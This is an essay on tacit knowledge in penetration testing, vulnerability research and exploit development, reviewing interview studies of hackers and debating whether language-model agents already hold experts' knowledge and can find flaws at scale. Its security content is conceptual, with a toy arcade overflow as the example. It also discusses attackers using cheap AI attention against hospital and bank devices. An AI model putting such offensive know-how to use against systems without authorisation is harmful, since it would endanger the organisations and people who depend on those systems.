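# Tacit knowledge in penetration testing and exploit development, and whether language models can learn it

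## What the work is, and what makes part of the skill tacit

Penetration testers, vulnerability researchers and exploit developers look for weaknesses in computer systems and show what an attacker could do with them. Manuals, courses and published reports teach much of the skill, but some of it is not written down. Experienced practitioners often sense that part of a program deserves a closer look, or that a promising approach will not work, but cannot explain why they think so. Philosophers and sociologists call knowledge tacit when a person uses it reliably but has not put it into words, or cannot. Whether a language model, a program that learns chiefly from text, can acquire such knowledge depends a good deal on whether it could be put into words.

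### Testing, finding and exploiting

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a client's system and report how the break-in worked. The tester has a list of permitted targets and can use any way in, including an old flaw that the client forgot to repair. Vulnerability research is the search for unknown security flaws in software. A researcher may spend months on one program, often with a copy to take apart, and hopes to find a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker when someone discovers or uses it. Exploit development is the writing of a program, called an exploit, that uses a known flaw to reliably make the target do something forbidden.

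An invented arcade game shows how the three fit together. At the end of a round, the player types three initials for the high-score table. The program stores the initials in three neighbouring cells of memory and the score in the next cell. A vulnerability researcher with a copy of the game goes to the initials screen first, because it is the only place where the program accepts text from strangers, and wonders whether the programmer ever thought about a fourth letter. This is only a suspicion until the researcher types a fourth letter and the table shows a score that nobody earned. The program never counts the letters, so the extra one goes into the cell that holds the score. This flaw belongs to an old bug class, or recurring type of flaw, in which a program writes past the end of the space meant for a piece of data.

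An exploit developer wants to turn a score that jumps to some odd number into first place, on demand, on every machine of that model. Memory stores letters as numbers, so the extra letter determines the score, and the best letter is easy to find. But the trick fails on a second machine, because the program there saves the true score again a moment after the player types the initials. The developer has to work out when that happens and enter the extra letter afterwards. After several rounds of trying, watching and adjusting, the developer has a short program that presses the keys at the right moment and gets first place every time.

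Now suppose that the arcade's owner hires a penetration tester for a week to find out whether a visitor could take prizes without winning them. The tester has no copy of the code and faces a live target, which is a running system that the tester sees only from outside and whose defenders, here the attendant, may notice or react. The way in might be the high-score flaw, or it might be the service menu if its passcode is still the one in the manual. The owner wants to hear about either, regardless of which is cleverer.

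In the conference keynote *Vulnerability Research in the Age of AI*, Esage (2024) distinguished finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them by the kind of thinking each requires. Finding them depends on pattern recognition, so the researcher needs a stock of known vulnerability patterns and the ability to test a hypothesis. Exploit development means manipulating a flaw until the program reaches a desired state, which requires reasoning in a tight loop of trial and result while the goal stays fixed. Esage has worked in security since 1999 and runs a firm that trains such researchers, so the distinction is backed by long experience, though not by measurements. The two kinds of thinking probably overlap more than the slides show. Even in the arcade, the researcher had to try something and watch what happened, and a developer who has met a late-saving program before will recognise the next one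 sooner.

### Where to look, what to drop, how to read a target

Large programs run to millions of lines, and nobody reads them all with equal care, so researchers have to judge where flaws are likely to be. The initials screen was an easy guess, and the researcher could give a reason for it. A web browser has many places that take in data from untrusted sources, and a practitioner who picks a good one after an afternoon's reading may only be able to say that the code looked wrong.

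A tester also has to decide which leads to drop. A lead is a clue that may point to a usable flaw. Suppose an arcade machine's screen flickers whenever two buttons are pressed together. The cause could be a mistake in the program or a loose wire. If the tester has a week, an hour on the flicker is reasonable and three days is far too long, but there is no rule for when to stop between the two.

Practitioners must also judge what a target's behavior means, especially in penetration tests, where they can't see the code. A slightly longer delay than usual before the machine rejects an entry, or an error message worded differently from the others, is evidence about how the system works internally, and may also be evidence that somebody is watching. The theory of tacit knowledge gives reasons to expect that practitioners make these judgments by feel, but only studies of practitioners can show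 how far they do.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who started *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". In the standard example, people can pick out a face they know among a million others but usually cannot say how. Polanyi described in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) how the British police tried to get around this with a file of 550 slides of features such as eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness chose the nearest matches. The resulting picture was still only one clue among others.

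*The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) explains why experts cannot always say how they know something. It distinguishes focal awareness of the thing a person attends to from subsidiary awareness of the clues they rely on to attend to it. Someone who first feels their way through the dark with a stick notices jerks against the palm. With practice, they feel the tip of the stick touching a wall instead, although the hand still receives every jerk. Turning attention back to the clues spoils the performance, as when a pianist thinks about their fingers and freezes. If this is right, an expert who cannot explain a hunch need not be lazy or secretive, because the clues only work while the expert is attending to something else.

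Polanyi cited an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary as support. They briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify them when asked. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding but, by Polanyi's account, accepted it in 1960. A hacker's hunch is similar in that the hacker responds reliably to a real pattern without being able to say what prompted the response. But the experimental task was very small, and Polanyi treated the result as confirmation of a theory that rested mainly on other evidence.

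A rule for a skill can exist and still be no help to the learner. A cyclist who tips by an angle α stays upright by steering into a curve whose radius r is proportional to the square of the speed v divided by that angle:

r ∝ v²/α

Nobody learns to ride by memorising this. A driving manual is more useful, but only once the learner sits at the wheel and finds out what its words refer to, and eventually the driver stops consciously thinking about the text. Polanyi concluded from such cases that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. He included science, because no rules explain how anyone finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. Vulnerability research is also an inquiry of this kind, and the suspicion that starts it is the hardest step to reduce to a rule.

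The famous slogan doesn't specify whether "cannot tell" means at a given moment or ever, a question Thornton (2013) raised in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*. Polanyi had already partly answered it. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill, and the performer had the skill before anyone identified them. So a piece of knowledge may be tacit today and partly written down tomorrow. Polanyi added that such studies are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the fragments must still discover the knack of putting them together.

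### Secret, unwritten and unsayable

The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades studying the difference between knowledge people cannot put into words and knowledge they have not yet put into words. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser that already worked in the United States. No scientist built a working one from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who knew how.

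A later case shows how many things can be missing from a written account. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) studied attempts to repeat a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings once it is set vibrating. A Moscow group had made the measurement some 20 years before Western laboratories repeated it in the summer of 1999. Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, both without success. They succeeded during a second visit to Glasgow. Collins sorted the kinds of knowledge that can pass between people on such visits. People may have kept a trick to themselves, or a journal may have had no room for it. They may have left something out because it never occurred to them that others needed to be told. Some things have to be shown, and some habits matter although nobody had noticed them. People also have abilities,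 such as forming correct sentences in their own language, that they use without knowing how.

Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, reduced the list to three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins called it tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Science can in principle spell it out, as the cycling formula does. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people absorb it by living there. Examples include the rules of a language and knowing how to ride a bicycle through traffic. Collins held that nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", but allowed that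 a genius might one day explain the social and prove this wrong.

Collective knowledge is the hardest of the three to picture, but medicine has a good example. Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* discusses a written procedure for diagnosing a rash. The procedure depends on the patient finding the rash troublesome enough to see a doctor, a threshold that varies between cultures, and on the doctor being able to tell a rash from a bruise or a burn before consulting it.

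In hacking, knowledge of dead ends that nobody bothered to record would be relational. Desk work involves the body less, but Henry also counted limits of perception and attention as somatic, and a researcher who spots an irregularity in a screenful of numbers without knowing which number revealed it comes close. A sense of what a night-shift administrator would find odd, or of which shortcuts programmers take under a deadline, seems collective. In practice the kinds are mixed, and Collins noted that they feel alike to the person using them. An expert's "I can't explain it" is therefore weak evidence that no explanation exists, since perhaps nobody has asked the right question.

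Secrets are worth separating from other tacit knowledge, although Collins classes them as relational knowledge. A technique in a security firm's private notes is fully explicit inside the firm, but someone who learns only from public text has no more access to it than to a skill no one can describe. Publishing the notes would make the technique available. It takes an observer or a patient interviewer to bring out an unwritten habit, and people can learn a skill that no one can put into words only through practice and example.

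Collins counts a skill as less tacit once a machine can perform the task. A robot might ride a bicycle by following a formula, for example, which would make cycling less tacit than it seemed. Thornton objects that this confuses the knowledge with the task, since a skilled typist's knowledge does not change when an engineer builds a typing machine. The objection seems right, and it means that whether an expert can explain how to do a job is a separate question from whether a machine can do it, perhaps by a different method.

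### How experts leave rules behind

Polanyi and Collins say little about the stages by which a learner who starts from instructions becomes an expert who cannot give any. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) describes five such stages, which Stuart Dreyfus, an applied mathematician, developed with his brother Hubert, a philosopher. A novice driver follows rules about features that anyone can recognise, such as changing to second gear when the speedometer shows 10. An advanced beginner also goes by the sound of the engine, which drivers have to learn from examples because no list of features captures it. When there is too much to notice, the competent driver chooses a plan that determines what to ignore, and feels responsible if the choice turns out badly. A proficient driver senses at once that the car is entering a wet bend too fast but still has to decide what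 to do about it. An expert eases off the accelerator without having to decide. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) adds a further stage, mastery, for the highly skilled.

On this account, as learners gain experience they divide situations that once looked alike into finer classes, each with its own response. Dreyfus cited an estimate that an expert chess player can distinguish roughly 100,000 types of position. These distinctions replace the learner's rules. Polanyi's driver, by contrast, absorbs the manual and continues to use it unconsciously. If Dreyfus is right, an expert who states rules to an interviewer may be describing what beginners use.

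The Dreyfus model has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. In one striking demonstration, which involved a single player, the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second, and still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Otherwise, Dreyfus relied mainly on careful description of what skilled action is like, along with studies of student nurses. Dreyfus also granted that experts go back to deliberate reasoning when they meet an unfamiliar situation. Vulnerability researchers look for flaws that nobody has seen before, so even on this theory they should spend a fair part of their day reasoning deliberately.

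### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. The model predicts the next piece, and an automatic procedure adjusts its billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to success more likely. The model attempts a task many times, and a program called a verifier checks whether each attempt succeeded. Capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), in which hackers attack systems built to contain a solvable flaw, suit this training well because finding the flaw usually yields a hidden piece of text that a program can check. A model has to act as well as write to do this work, so it runs as an agent, which means it uses tools, reads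 the results and chooses its next step in a loop. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks.

Developers can train language models on two kinds of record of hacking skill, write-ups and trajectories. A write-up is a published account of how someone found a flaw or solved a contest challenge, written afterwards by an author who chooses what to include. A trajectory records the sequence of actions and results in one attempt at a task, including the steps that failed.

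## What studies of expert hackers have found

Write-ups and trajectories record what a hacker did, but seldom why the hacker looked in one place and not another. A few researchers have interviewed practitioners to find out, and even fewer have watched them work. Their studies are small and rely mostly on what participants remember. They consistently find that experienced hackers draw on what they have seen before, but provide much weaker evidence that the resulting instincts are right.

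### Fifteen experts, one job each

The study that addresses the question most directly appeared in June 2026 on the blog of Bugcrowd, a company that connects businesses with freelance hackers. Plushcap's *Bugcrowd Blog*, an index of the company's posts, lists the author as Andrew Wilson, Bugcrowd's vice-president for offensive AI. Wilson did the research for a doctorate and was about to present it at the International Conference on Naturalistic Decision Making, which covers how people make decisions in real work, such as medicine or firefighting. ShadowBox Training's *Save the Date* (2025) had announced the conference for the week the post appeared, at the University of Virginia.

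Wilson has worked with more than 200 hackers since 2012. When asked how they start on a target, they repeatedly said that they used the application for a while and "kind of knew where to look", but they struggled to explain how they knew. For the formal study, Wilson interviewed 15 recognised experts, all security consultants, CTF competitors or bug bounty hunters (freelancers who earn rewards for reporting flaws). The interviews followed the Critical Decision Method, a technique from cognitive science in which the interviewer and expert go over one real event several times. People who cannot explain their skill in general can often describe in detail what they did on a specific occasion.

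Each expert chose a past job, and Wilson went through it with them four times. The first pass produced a timeline, and the second added circumstances, such as how far into the job the expert was, whether time was short and whether earlier attempts had failed. On the third, Wilson asked what had caught the expert's attention, and which surroundings and past experiences had shaped each decision. The last pass covered alternatives, such as where a less experienced person would have got stuck and why. If the job had been the arcade, the expert might have answered that a novice would have spent three days on the flickering screen, which the expert had dismissed without a thought.

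Twelve of the 15 experts never mentioned methodology as a factor in their decisions. Methodology here means the published step-by-step testing guides that the industry has spent over a decade writing. The other three said it helped them organise and report their work and had shaped their learning, but that they did not follow it during a test. The experts talked instead about their past experience. A former software engineer recognised a type of flaw from having once written code with the same mistake. A CTF player saw that the designer of a login process had followed a pattern familiar from a competition. A consultant concentrated on one area because earlier clients had had trouble with the same vendor's products.

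Wilson interprets these accounts with the recognition-primed decision model, which the psychologist Gary Klein developed from studies of firefighters. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, the first fire chief Klein interviewed said the interview would be short because "I don't make decisions." The chief claimed to follow protocol, but dropped the claim when Klein asked to see it. In the model, an expert under pressure recognises the situation as a familiar kind, and a course of action comes to mind with that recognition, without the expert listing and comparing options. The expert then imagines carrying it out, and either goes ahead or adjusts the plan if they foresee a problem.

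A penetration tester in the arcade might recognise the service menu as the sort that owners never reconfigure, and immediately think of the passcode in the manual. The tester then imagines the attempt, realises that the machine will beep and the attendant will look up, and decides to wait until the attendant is busy. If asked later why they had not tried the coin slot instead, the tester might have no answer, because they never considered it. The model therefore explains both why experts choose quickly and why they find it hard to justify their choices. Some hunters already think of their work this way. Bugcrowd's *Recognition Primed Bug Bounty Hunting*, a talk by a hunter with a background in the emergency services, applies the model to everyday questions such as where to look next.

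The third pass of Wilson's interviews asked experts about their past experience, so it is not very surprising that they talked about it. It is more informative that they didn't mention methodology, since nothing prevented them from bringing it up, but this doesn't show that they didn't use it. Experts would leave a methodology's rules out of their accounts whether they have outgrown them, as Dreyfus held, or still follow them unconsciously, like Polanyi's driver.

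The choice of job also matters, because most people asked for a notable hack will pick one where an unlikely connection worked, rather than one where a routine check found forgotten passwords. Wilson expected this answer before starting, and works for a company whose business depends on customers paying for hackers with varied backgrounds. The blog post doesn't include transcripts or the rules for classifying answers. The sample is also so small that, even if it had been drawn at random from experts, 12 out of 15 would be compatible with a true share from about half to 96%.

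### The cues testers go by

An earlier study gives methodology a larger role. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, interviewed 12 professionals who test clients' systems, for 55 minutes on average. The participants had an average of nine years' experience, worked mostly in Central Europe and were all men. All of them combined intuitive exploration with systematic checks against lists or standards when testing web applications. Stahl (2025), in *Intuition in Penetration Testing*, a master's thesis based on interviews with 11 testers, also reports that intuition often accompanies methodical testing. So a tester may well go through a checklist, yet not use it to find the flaws worth describing in an interview.

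The participants often said that intuition guided their exploration. Happe and Cito asked follow-up questions about that intuition and sorted the answers into seven kinds of cue.

| Cue | What testers told Happe and Cito |
|---|---|
| Cost to an attacker | Try a server that lacks updates before taking on a little-known protocol |
| Experience | Look for flaws seen before, including mistakes the tester used to make as a programmer |
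| Familiar client | A repeat customer tends to have the same problems as last time |
| Features | A function for uploading files is interesting straight away |
| Technology | Some tools, above all the web programming language PHP, promise an easy time |
| Unexpected behaviour | Learn how the application should respond, then look for responses that don't fit |
| Plain intuition | Some organ "tingles" when an operation looks fishy |

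Testers could put most of these into words once somebody asked. For example, they thought upload functions deserved a look because they considered such functions hard to build securely, and anyone can write that down. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge. What a tester knows about a familiar client is just as easy to put into words, but it is confidential, so few outsiders will ever read it.

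Testers can put only part of their experience into words. A former C programmer can name the errors they used to make, but spotting the same error in a stranger's code, where the names and order are different, takes more than knowing what it is called. Unexpected behaviour is even harder to write down, because a tester has many expectations about how a program should respond and notices most of them only when the program violates them. The tingling organ is the only cue with no content, and the tester who mentioned it apologised in advance for sounding esoteric.

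The list also leaves out how testers weigh one cue against another. A large application may have a dozen features that are hard to build securely, and none of the quotations explains how a tester with a week picks the two or three to examine. Still, researchers who study defenders think that much of this kind of knowledge can be passed on. Schaltegger, Ambuehl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Critical Role of Expert Intuition in Cyber Incident Response*, studied people who respond to break-ins and recommended building experts' schemas, their stored patterns of what goes with what, into training and decision tools. That advice assumes that someone can work out what experts' schemas are, at least roughly. Wilson's view that the findings also matter for people who build harnesses for AI agents depends on the same assumption.

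### Expectations and surprises

The sixth cue relies on what Happe and Cito call a mental model, a working picture of how the target ought to behave. Testers bring part of it from earlier jobs and build the rest as they go. The contents depend on the kind of test. For a web application, the model may be a set of rules about who may see what. Testers of company networks model what data the company keeps and where, so that they recognise a valuable file when they find it. Red teams, who imitate a real attacker pursuing a particular goal over a month or more, model how the whole company works, because they have to behave in ways that its staff would expect.

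Suppose an online shop lets customers see their own orders and staff see everyone's. If the client supplies no documentation, the tester works out these rules from experience and by trying things. The tester then logs in as a customer, requests something that only staff should see, and expects a refusal. Happe and Cito describe a less clear result, where the shop returns a page of data and the tester cannot tell whether it belongs to this customer or to somebody else. Testers could ask the client, but they avoid this because it takes time.

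Error messages are similarly ambiguous. When a tester sends an altered request and gets an error back, the cause may be a security flaw, a filter that has correctly blocked the request, or an ordinary fault of no use to an attacker. The tester has to guess which it is to decide what to try next. The interviewees could describe this problem clearly, but the study doesn't explain how they resolve it in a given case, and an interview held months later is a poor way to find out.

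The studies contain even less on when to drop a lead. Happe and Cito's participants ruled out some kinds of work in advance. One said that nobody hunts for zero-days during a test of a company's internal network, which usually takes seven to ten days. Testers of industrial systems often have to give up analysing an undocumented protocol because they run out of time. A newcomer could quickly learn these rules and deadlines, but they don't cover the hour-by-hour decision about whether a half-promising clue deserves more work.

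The participants disagreed about whether people can learn this intuition. Some said that nobody is born a super hacker, but one reported that the best testers among their peers had behaved like hackers in kindergarten. That account is second-hand, and even if true it might reflect early interest more than talent. Both sides agreed that practice improves the skill. Stahl's interviewees credited mentors and emotional resilience as well as professional experience. If mentors matter, some of the knowledge probably passes between people who work together, as it did among the laser builders and sapphire physicists Collins studied.

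### Same procedure, different past

The studies described so far interviewed only experienced people, so they cannot show how experts differ from others. Votipka's doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland compared hackers, who specialised in security, with testers, who checked software before release for faults of every kind, including security flaws. It drew on 25 interviews that Votipka and colleagues had published as *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018). Both groups followed the same process in looking for vulnerabilities, but they differed in the variety of security experience that informed their search.

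This fits Wilson's finding well and comes from a separate group of interviews. If novices and experts take the same steps in the same order, a better description of the steps will not turn a novice into an expert. But here too the evidence is what people said about their work, and two people may describe the same process while doing rather different things at each stage. Interviews also cannot show that varied experience causes the better results, because people with a talent for finding flaws might seek out more varied work.

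In *I'm trying to learn. . . and I'm shooting myself in the foot*, Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues observed 37 beginners in 51 attempts to exploit small practice programs, each with a deliberate flaw. The participants knew how to program and how a computer's memory works, but had little or no experience exploiting flaws. They had an hour, thought aloud and could search the web. They received a hint every ten minutes, starting with the name of the flaw and then its location. The researchers classified 3,950 events in the recordings, such as mistakes and visits to web pages.

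Thirty participants remained stuck at the first step until they got the hint with the name. Before that, many did not know what to type into a search engine, which Mattei and colleagues call search paralysis. One participant said a class had taught students not to use a certain function, but never how an attacker would exploit it. Another was relieved to finally have something to look up after getting the hint. This part of what beginners lack is completely explicit and only a few words long, but they can't easily search for words they don't know.

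Knowing the flaw's name did not help participants much. They visited more web pages while trying to understand how to use the flaw than at any other step. Of the 25 who showed frustration, 21 did so while trying to apply what they had read about exploitation to the program in front of them. The researchers had given participants a reference sheet with every command needed for a solution and explained each one, but many dismissed the commands as irrelevant or did not know how to use them. Twenty-four people forgot to reverse the order of the bytes in a memory address, which the machine required. Several had learned about byte order in class, and one remembered thinking it wasn't really important.

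So participants often knew the relevant fact but didn't recognize that it mattered at that moment. Polanyi's learner driver has the same trouble applying what the manual says. This may also be why 12 participants turned to chatbots, some of them to interpret a tool's output. One said that when a web page lacks the answer, you can't ask it a follow-up question.

The participants solved 41% of the challenges, but they received regular hints, so that figure is not a useful measure of skill. The experiment also included no experts, because the researchers excluded people who solved the programs without looking anything up. It shows what separates beginners from people who can solve an entry-level exercise. The gap in skill between the latter group and the hackers in Wilson's study is much larger, and none of these studies observed anyone progressing from one level to the other.

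### Is the intuition real knowledge?

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for showing how intuition misleads people, agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict the outcome, which is roughly true of firefighting and hardly true of share prices. The expert must also have had a long opportunity to learn those regularities, with quick and clear feedback. An expert's confidence does not show whether either condition is met.

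Hacking meets the first condition fairly well. Programmers keep making the same mistakes, which is why bug classes exist, and companies reuse one another's software along with its flaws. But these patterns change. Happe and Cito's participants complained that some attacks common ten years earlier now rarely work on web applications, because development frameworks prevent them automatically. A tester who learned to expect those flaws has to unlearn the habit. The low opinion of PHP might reflect sound experience or an outdated prejudice, and a tester who always checks PHP first will have trouble telling which.

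Defenders can also tamper with the cues that hackers rely on. In *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers*, Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2026) gave professional red teamers missions in a practice network. One server had features that suggested a particular vulnerability but were out of place there, so the vulnerability was extremely unlikely to exist. The experts tended to go by appearances and ignore how improbable the flaw was, and their performance dropped significantly. Looking twice at something that resembles a flaw is still a good habit on an ordinary network, where nobody has put it there as bait.

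The second condition is harder to meet because hackers get feedback on only some of their judgments. A hacker who tries to exploit a suspected flaw usually learns soon whether it works, but one who skips a page because it looks dull doesn't find out whether it had a flaw. CTFs give better feedback because write-ups published afterwards show players what they missed. On real systems, hackers get one-sided feedback on where to look and almost none on when to give up. Their judgments about what a response means probably have the best chance of becoming reliable, at least when the next request can show whether they were right.

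Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who had a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, and so infected those same patients. Happe and Cito concede that penetration testing may have a milder version of this problem. Testers may find flaws in the areas they favor because they search there, and overlook many elsewhere. Finding one flaw draws more attention to an area, which tends to turn up more flaws and makes the original choice look even better. Happe and Cito call this selection and survivorship bias.

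Stories of success cannot show whether testers' hunches are better than chance. Suppose that a web application has 200 pages, and a tester has a hunch about 20 of them, examines those and finds flaws in two, a success rate of 10%. If the other 180 pages contain three flaws, a rate of under 2%, the hunches were very useful. If they contain 18 flaws, their rate is also 10%, and the tester would have done as well by choosing pages at random. The tester's experience is the same in both cases, and when asked about it a year later, the tester will describe one of the two hits. Wilson's 15 experts each described a single job of their own choosing, so their accounts cannot show whether their hunches were better than chance.

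To find out, a researcher would have to record testers' hunches before the search begins and then have somebody examine the rest of the program just as carefully, which none of these studies did. There is still reason to think that much of the intuition is sound, because several cues have a plausible explanation that doesn't depend on anyone's memory of success. Someone who has made a programming error knows what it looks like, and a vendor's next product may well contain the same faulty code as the last. Testers also seem to know that their intuition has limits. Happe and Cito's participants used checklists, automatic scans and second opinions from colleagues to catch what they had overlooked, partly because their attention flagged after three or four days on a web application.

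Experts may give the wrong reason for a correct hunch. The former engineer in Wilson's study may have recognised an old mistake, or may have noticed something else and thought of the old mistake while telling the story. *ASCEND Cognitive Task Analysis Study* (Gluck, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) collected data that could help distinguish these possibilities, as part of a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Five experts each spent about four and a half hours with the researchers. They first broke a typical CTF down into steps, listed the decisions it involves and drew diagrams showing which factors they believed affect others. Later they talked through a contest they had recently finished, then attempted two short challenges while thinking aloud, as software recorded every keystroke and command.

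The study aimed to compare how experts say they solve such problems with how they actually solve them. The published description covers the design in detail but not how often the two differed. The sample is tiny, and the two challenges together lasted only half an hour, too little time for anyone to grow tired of a lead. Thinking aloud also misses whatever experts do without putting it into words, but the keystroke records show where an expert went first even if the expert couldn't have said why.

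## The view that models already hold most of this knowledge

The studies of expert hackers don't establish how much of their apparent instinct is a large stock of facts. Some practitioners think it is mostly facts, and that language models have already absorbed them from published code and writing. The fullest statement of this view is *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay that Thomas Ptacek posted on 30 March 2026. Ptacek has worked in software security since 1995 and co-founded Matasano Security, once one of the largest American firms in the field. One reply also credits Erin Ptacek, but the essay describes Thomas's career, and Moore (2026), who recommended it the day it appeared, named only Thomas.

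### Why hackers learned about fonts

In the 1990s, Ptacek and other enthusiasts worked out how to write some of the first exploits for memory flaws by gathering around terminals at conferences and passing around a book on Unix crashes. They shared this "hidden knowledge", as Ptacek calls it, in person, much as scientists in the laboratories Collins studied shared how to build lasers. Within a decade, the best exploit developers were even talking about how software draws letters. They knew how font libraries laid out their data in memory and how the settings used to build those libraries changed the layout.

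These experts studied fonts to attack browsers, which are valuable and prestigious targets, not out of interest in the subject. Font code is complicated and handles a lot of data that an attacker can supply. Once a flaw had corrupted a program's memory, font code also gave the developer enough control to make an exploit reliable. Ptacek compares the subject to the organic chemistry exam that future doctors have to pass and expect never to think about again.

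If an expert glanced at a crash and went straight to the font code, a colleague who hadn't done this reading would think the expert had uncanny instincts. The example suggests that some of this instinct is recall of details that anyone patient enough could have looked up. Collins would call such knowledge relational, and training a model on the libraries' source code exposes it to the same details.

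The example explains less well how researchers first learned that fonts mattered. A rule such as "study complicated code that handles untrusted data" leads to fonts, but also to images, video and compressed files. Somebody had to find out which of these was worth months of work. Once that person had told a few colleagues, others could learn the answer as a fact.

### From bug classes to flaws

Ptacek starts by arguing that a model already encodes correlations between the parts of large systems before anyone shows it a program's code. These come from training on vast amounts of source code and include, for example, which components of Linux depend on which others. He says the model also encodes every documented bug class and the published ways of exploiting each one.

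Ptacek describes finding a flaw as matching code against those classes, then working out whether an attacker's input can reach the faulty code and do anything useful there. In the arcade example, the program fails to count letters at both the initials screen and the locked service menu, but a visitor can reach only the initials screen. Ptacek thinks language models are better at this kind of search than at almost anything else. An agent can check its guesses by testing whether an exploit works, and it can keep searching without getting bored.

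The argument extends beyond memory errors to web applications. Ptacek recalls that a dozen or so years ago, somebody found a way to take over websites built with Rails, a popular toolkit for web applications. The attack combined three obscure facts about the toolkit's internals that had been true for years, and it caused weeks of trouble across the Rails world. Ptacek holds that a model trained on the world's open-source web code already contains all this knowledge, and that somebody only has to ask it whether an outsider could take control.

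This is the boldest claim in the essay and has the least support. A model could probably state each of the three facts if asked, but that doesn't show it would have connected them before any person did. Testing a model on the Rails attack can't show this either, because models trained since the attack have descriptions of it in their training data.

Better evidence comes from Nicholas Carlini of the AI company Anthropic, who had a model search whole programs file by file with very little guidance. Carlini described the work on Security Cryptography Whatever, a podcast Ptacek co-hosts, in the episode *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026). He estimated that 90% of vulnerability research is matching code against patterns people have seen before. He could follow every report the model had produced, and none resembled the moves AlphaGo used to beat the best human Go players,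 which no person would have considered. One flaw in Linux had survived for 22 years, yet he could explain it in a page or two. Carlini is not neutral, because Anthropic sells the model, but these remarks make its achievements sound more ordinary.

Carlini also said that the model "doesn't need the intuition", because it can look everywhere. He expected to beat it if both had equal time on 300 lines of self-contained code. Carlini's claim differs from Ptacek's. A model that already has an expert's sense of where to look should do well even when it can look in only a few places. If it succeeds by looking everywhere, exhaustive search has made the expert's knowledge less necessary, but the model still doesn't have that knowledge. The essay relies on both ideas without separating them.

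### Scarce attention and dull findings

Ptacek argues that much of the world's software has stayed safe because few experts ever looked at it. Plenty of code in unglamorous products has never met even a fuzzer, a tool that bombards a program with altered inputs until something crashes. A simple inequality captures the economics. A search is worth the trouble when

p × V > c

where p is the chance of finding a usable flaw, V is what the flaw is worth to the searcher and c is the cost of the search. Suppose that a month of an expert's time costs $20,000 and gives a 10% chance of finding a flaw in an office printer worth $50,000. The expected return is $5,000, so the expert works on browsers instead. An agent with half the expert's chance of success has an expected return of $2,500, and if the search costs $500 it is well worth running.

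Ptacek now puts the price of elite attention at ε, an arbitrarily small quantity. He therefore expects attackers to stop choosing targets and attack everything, including the routers and printers of regional banks and hospitals. Repairing one of these devices may require someone to drive there and press a button. The agent in the printer example is only half as good as the expert, so Ptacek's argument about attention could be right even if models lack much of what experts know.

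Ptacek spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws for a living and recalls that "the most impactful findings tended to be the boring ones". Deep insight and the right friends sometimes helped, but Ptacek gives as much credit to determination, luck, incentives, basic programming skill and knowing the literature. Ptacek describes the work as 20% computer science and 80% giant jigsaw puzzles, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. Wilson's interviews would tend to give the opposite impression, because the experts chose which jobs to describe.

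A self-described AI sceptic agrees about the dull findings. *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, the sceptic's reply, points out that red teams still take over company networks with old favourite methods. A browser's elaborate defences don't protect a company whose website has an ordinary flaw that exposes its database. A couple of years earlier, the sceptic had tried a simple version of Carlini's method with ChatGPT, which reported only imaginary flaws, some of them in files that didn't exist. The sceptic's doubts were therefore mostly about how soon the method would become reliable.

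Michał Zalewski, who wrote the widely used fuzzer AFL, said in Security Cryptography Whatever's *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf* (2026) that a computer could now do vulnerability research as well as people or better, for much less money. In Zalewski's view, most security problems come down to understanding text on a scale that people could never manage. But Zalewski also said that most companies were not broken into through zero-days, and that the new tools mostly found flaws in software already known to be full of them. The tools had not found an endless supply of flaws in OpenSSH, a remote-login program that experts have examined closely for years. This fits the attention thesis well, since extra attention should achieve least in software that has already had plenty.

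### New flaws from familiar ideas

Researchers sometimes find flaws that look unlike any before them. *On LLMs and vulnerability research*, a post by the blogger devansh, argues that many of these combine familiar ideas in an unusual place. For example, two components interpret the same data differently, or data crosses a boundary that it shouldn't. In devansh's view, people take years to learn to notice such combinations, but models can do it because they were trained on an enormous amount of code and can use computation to connect the ideas.

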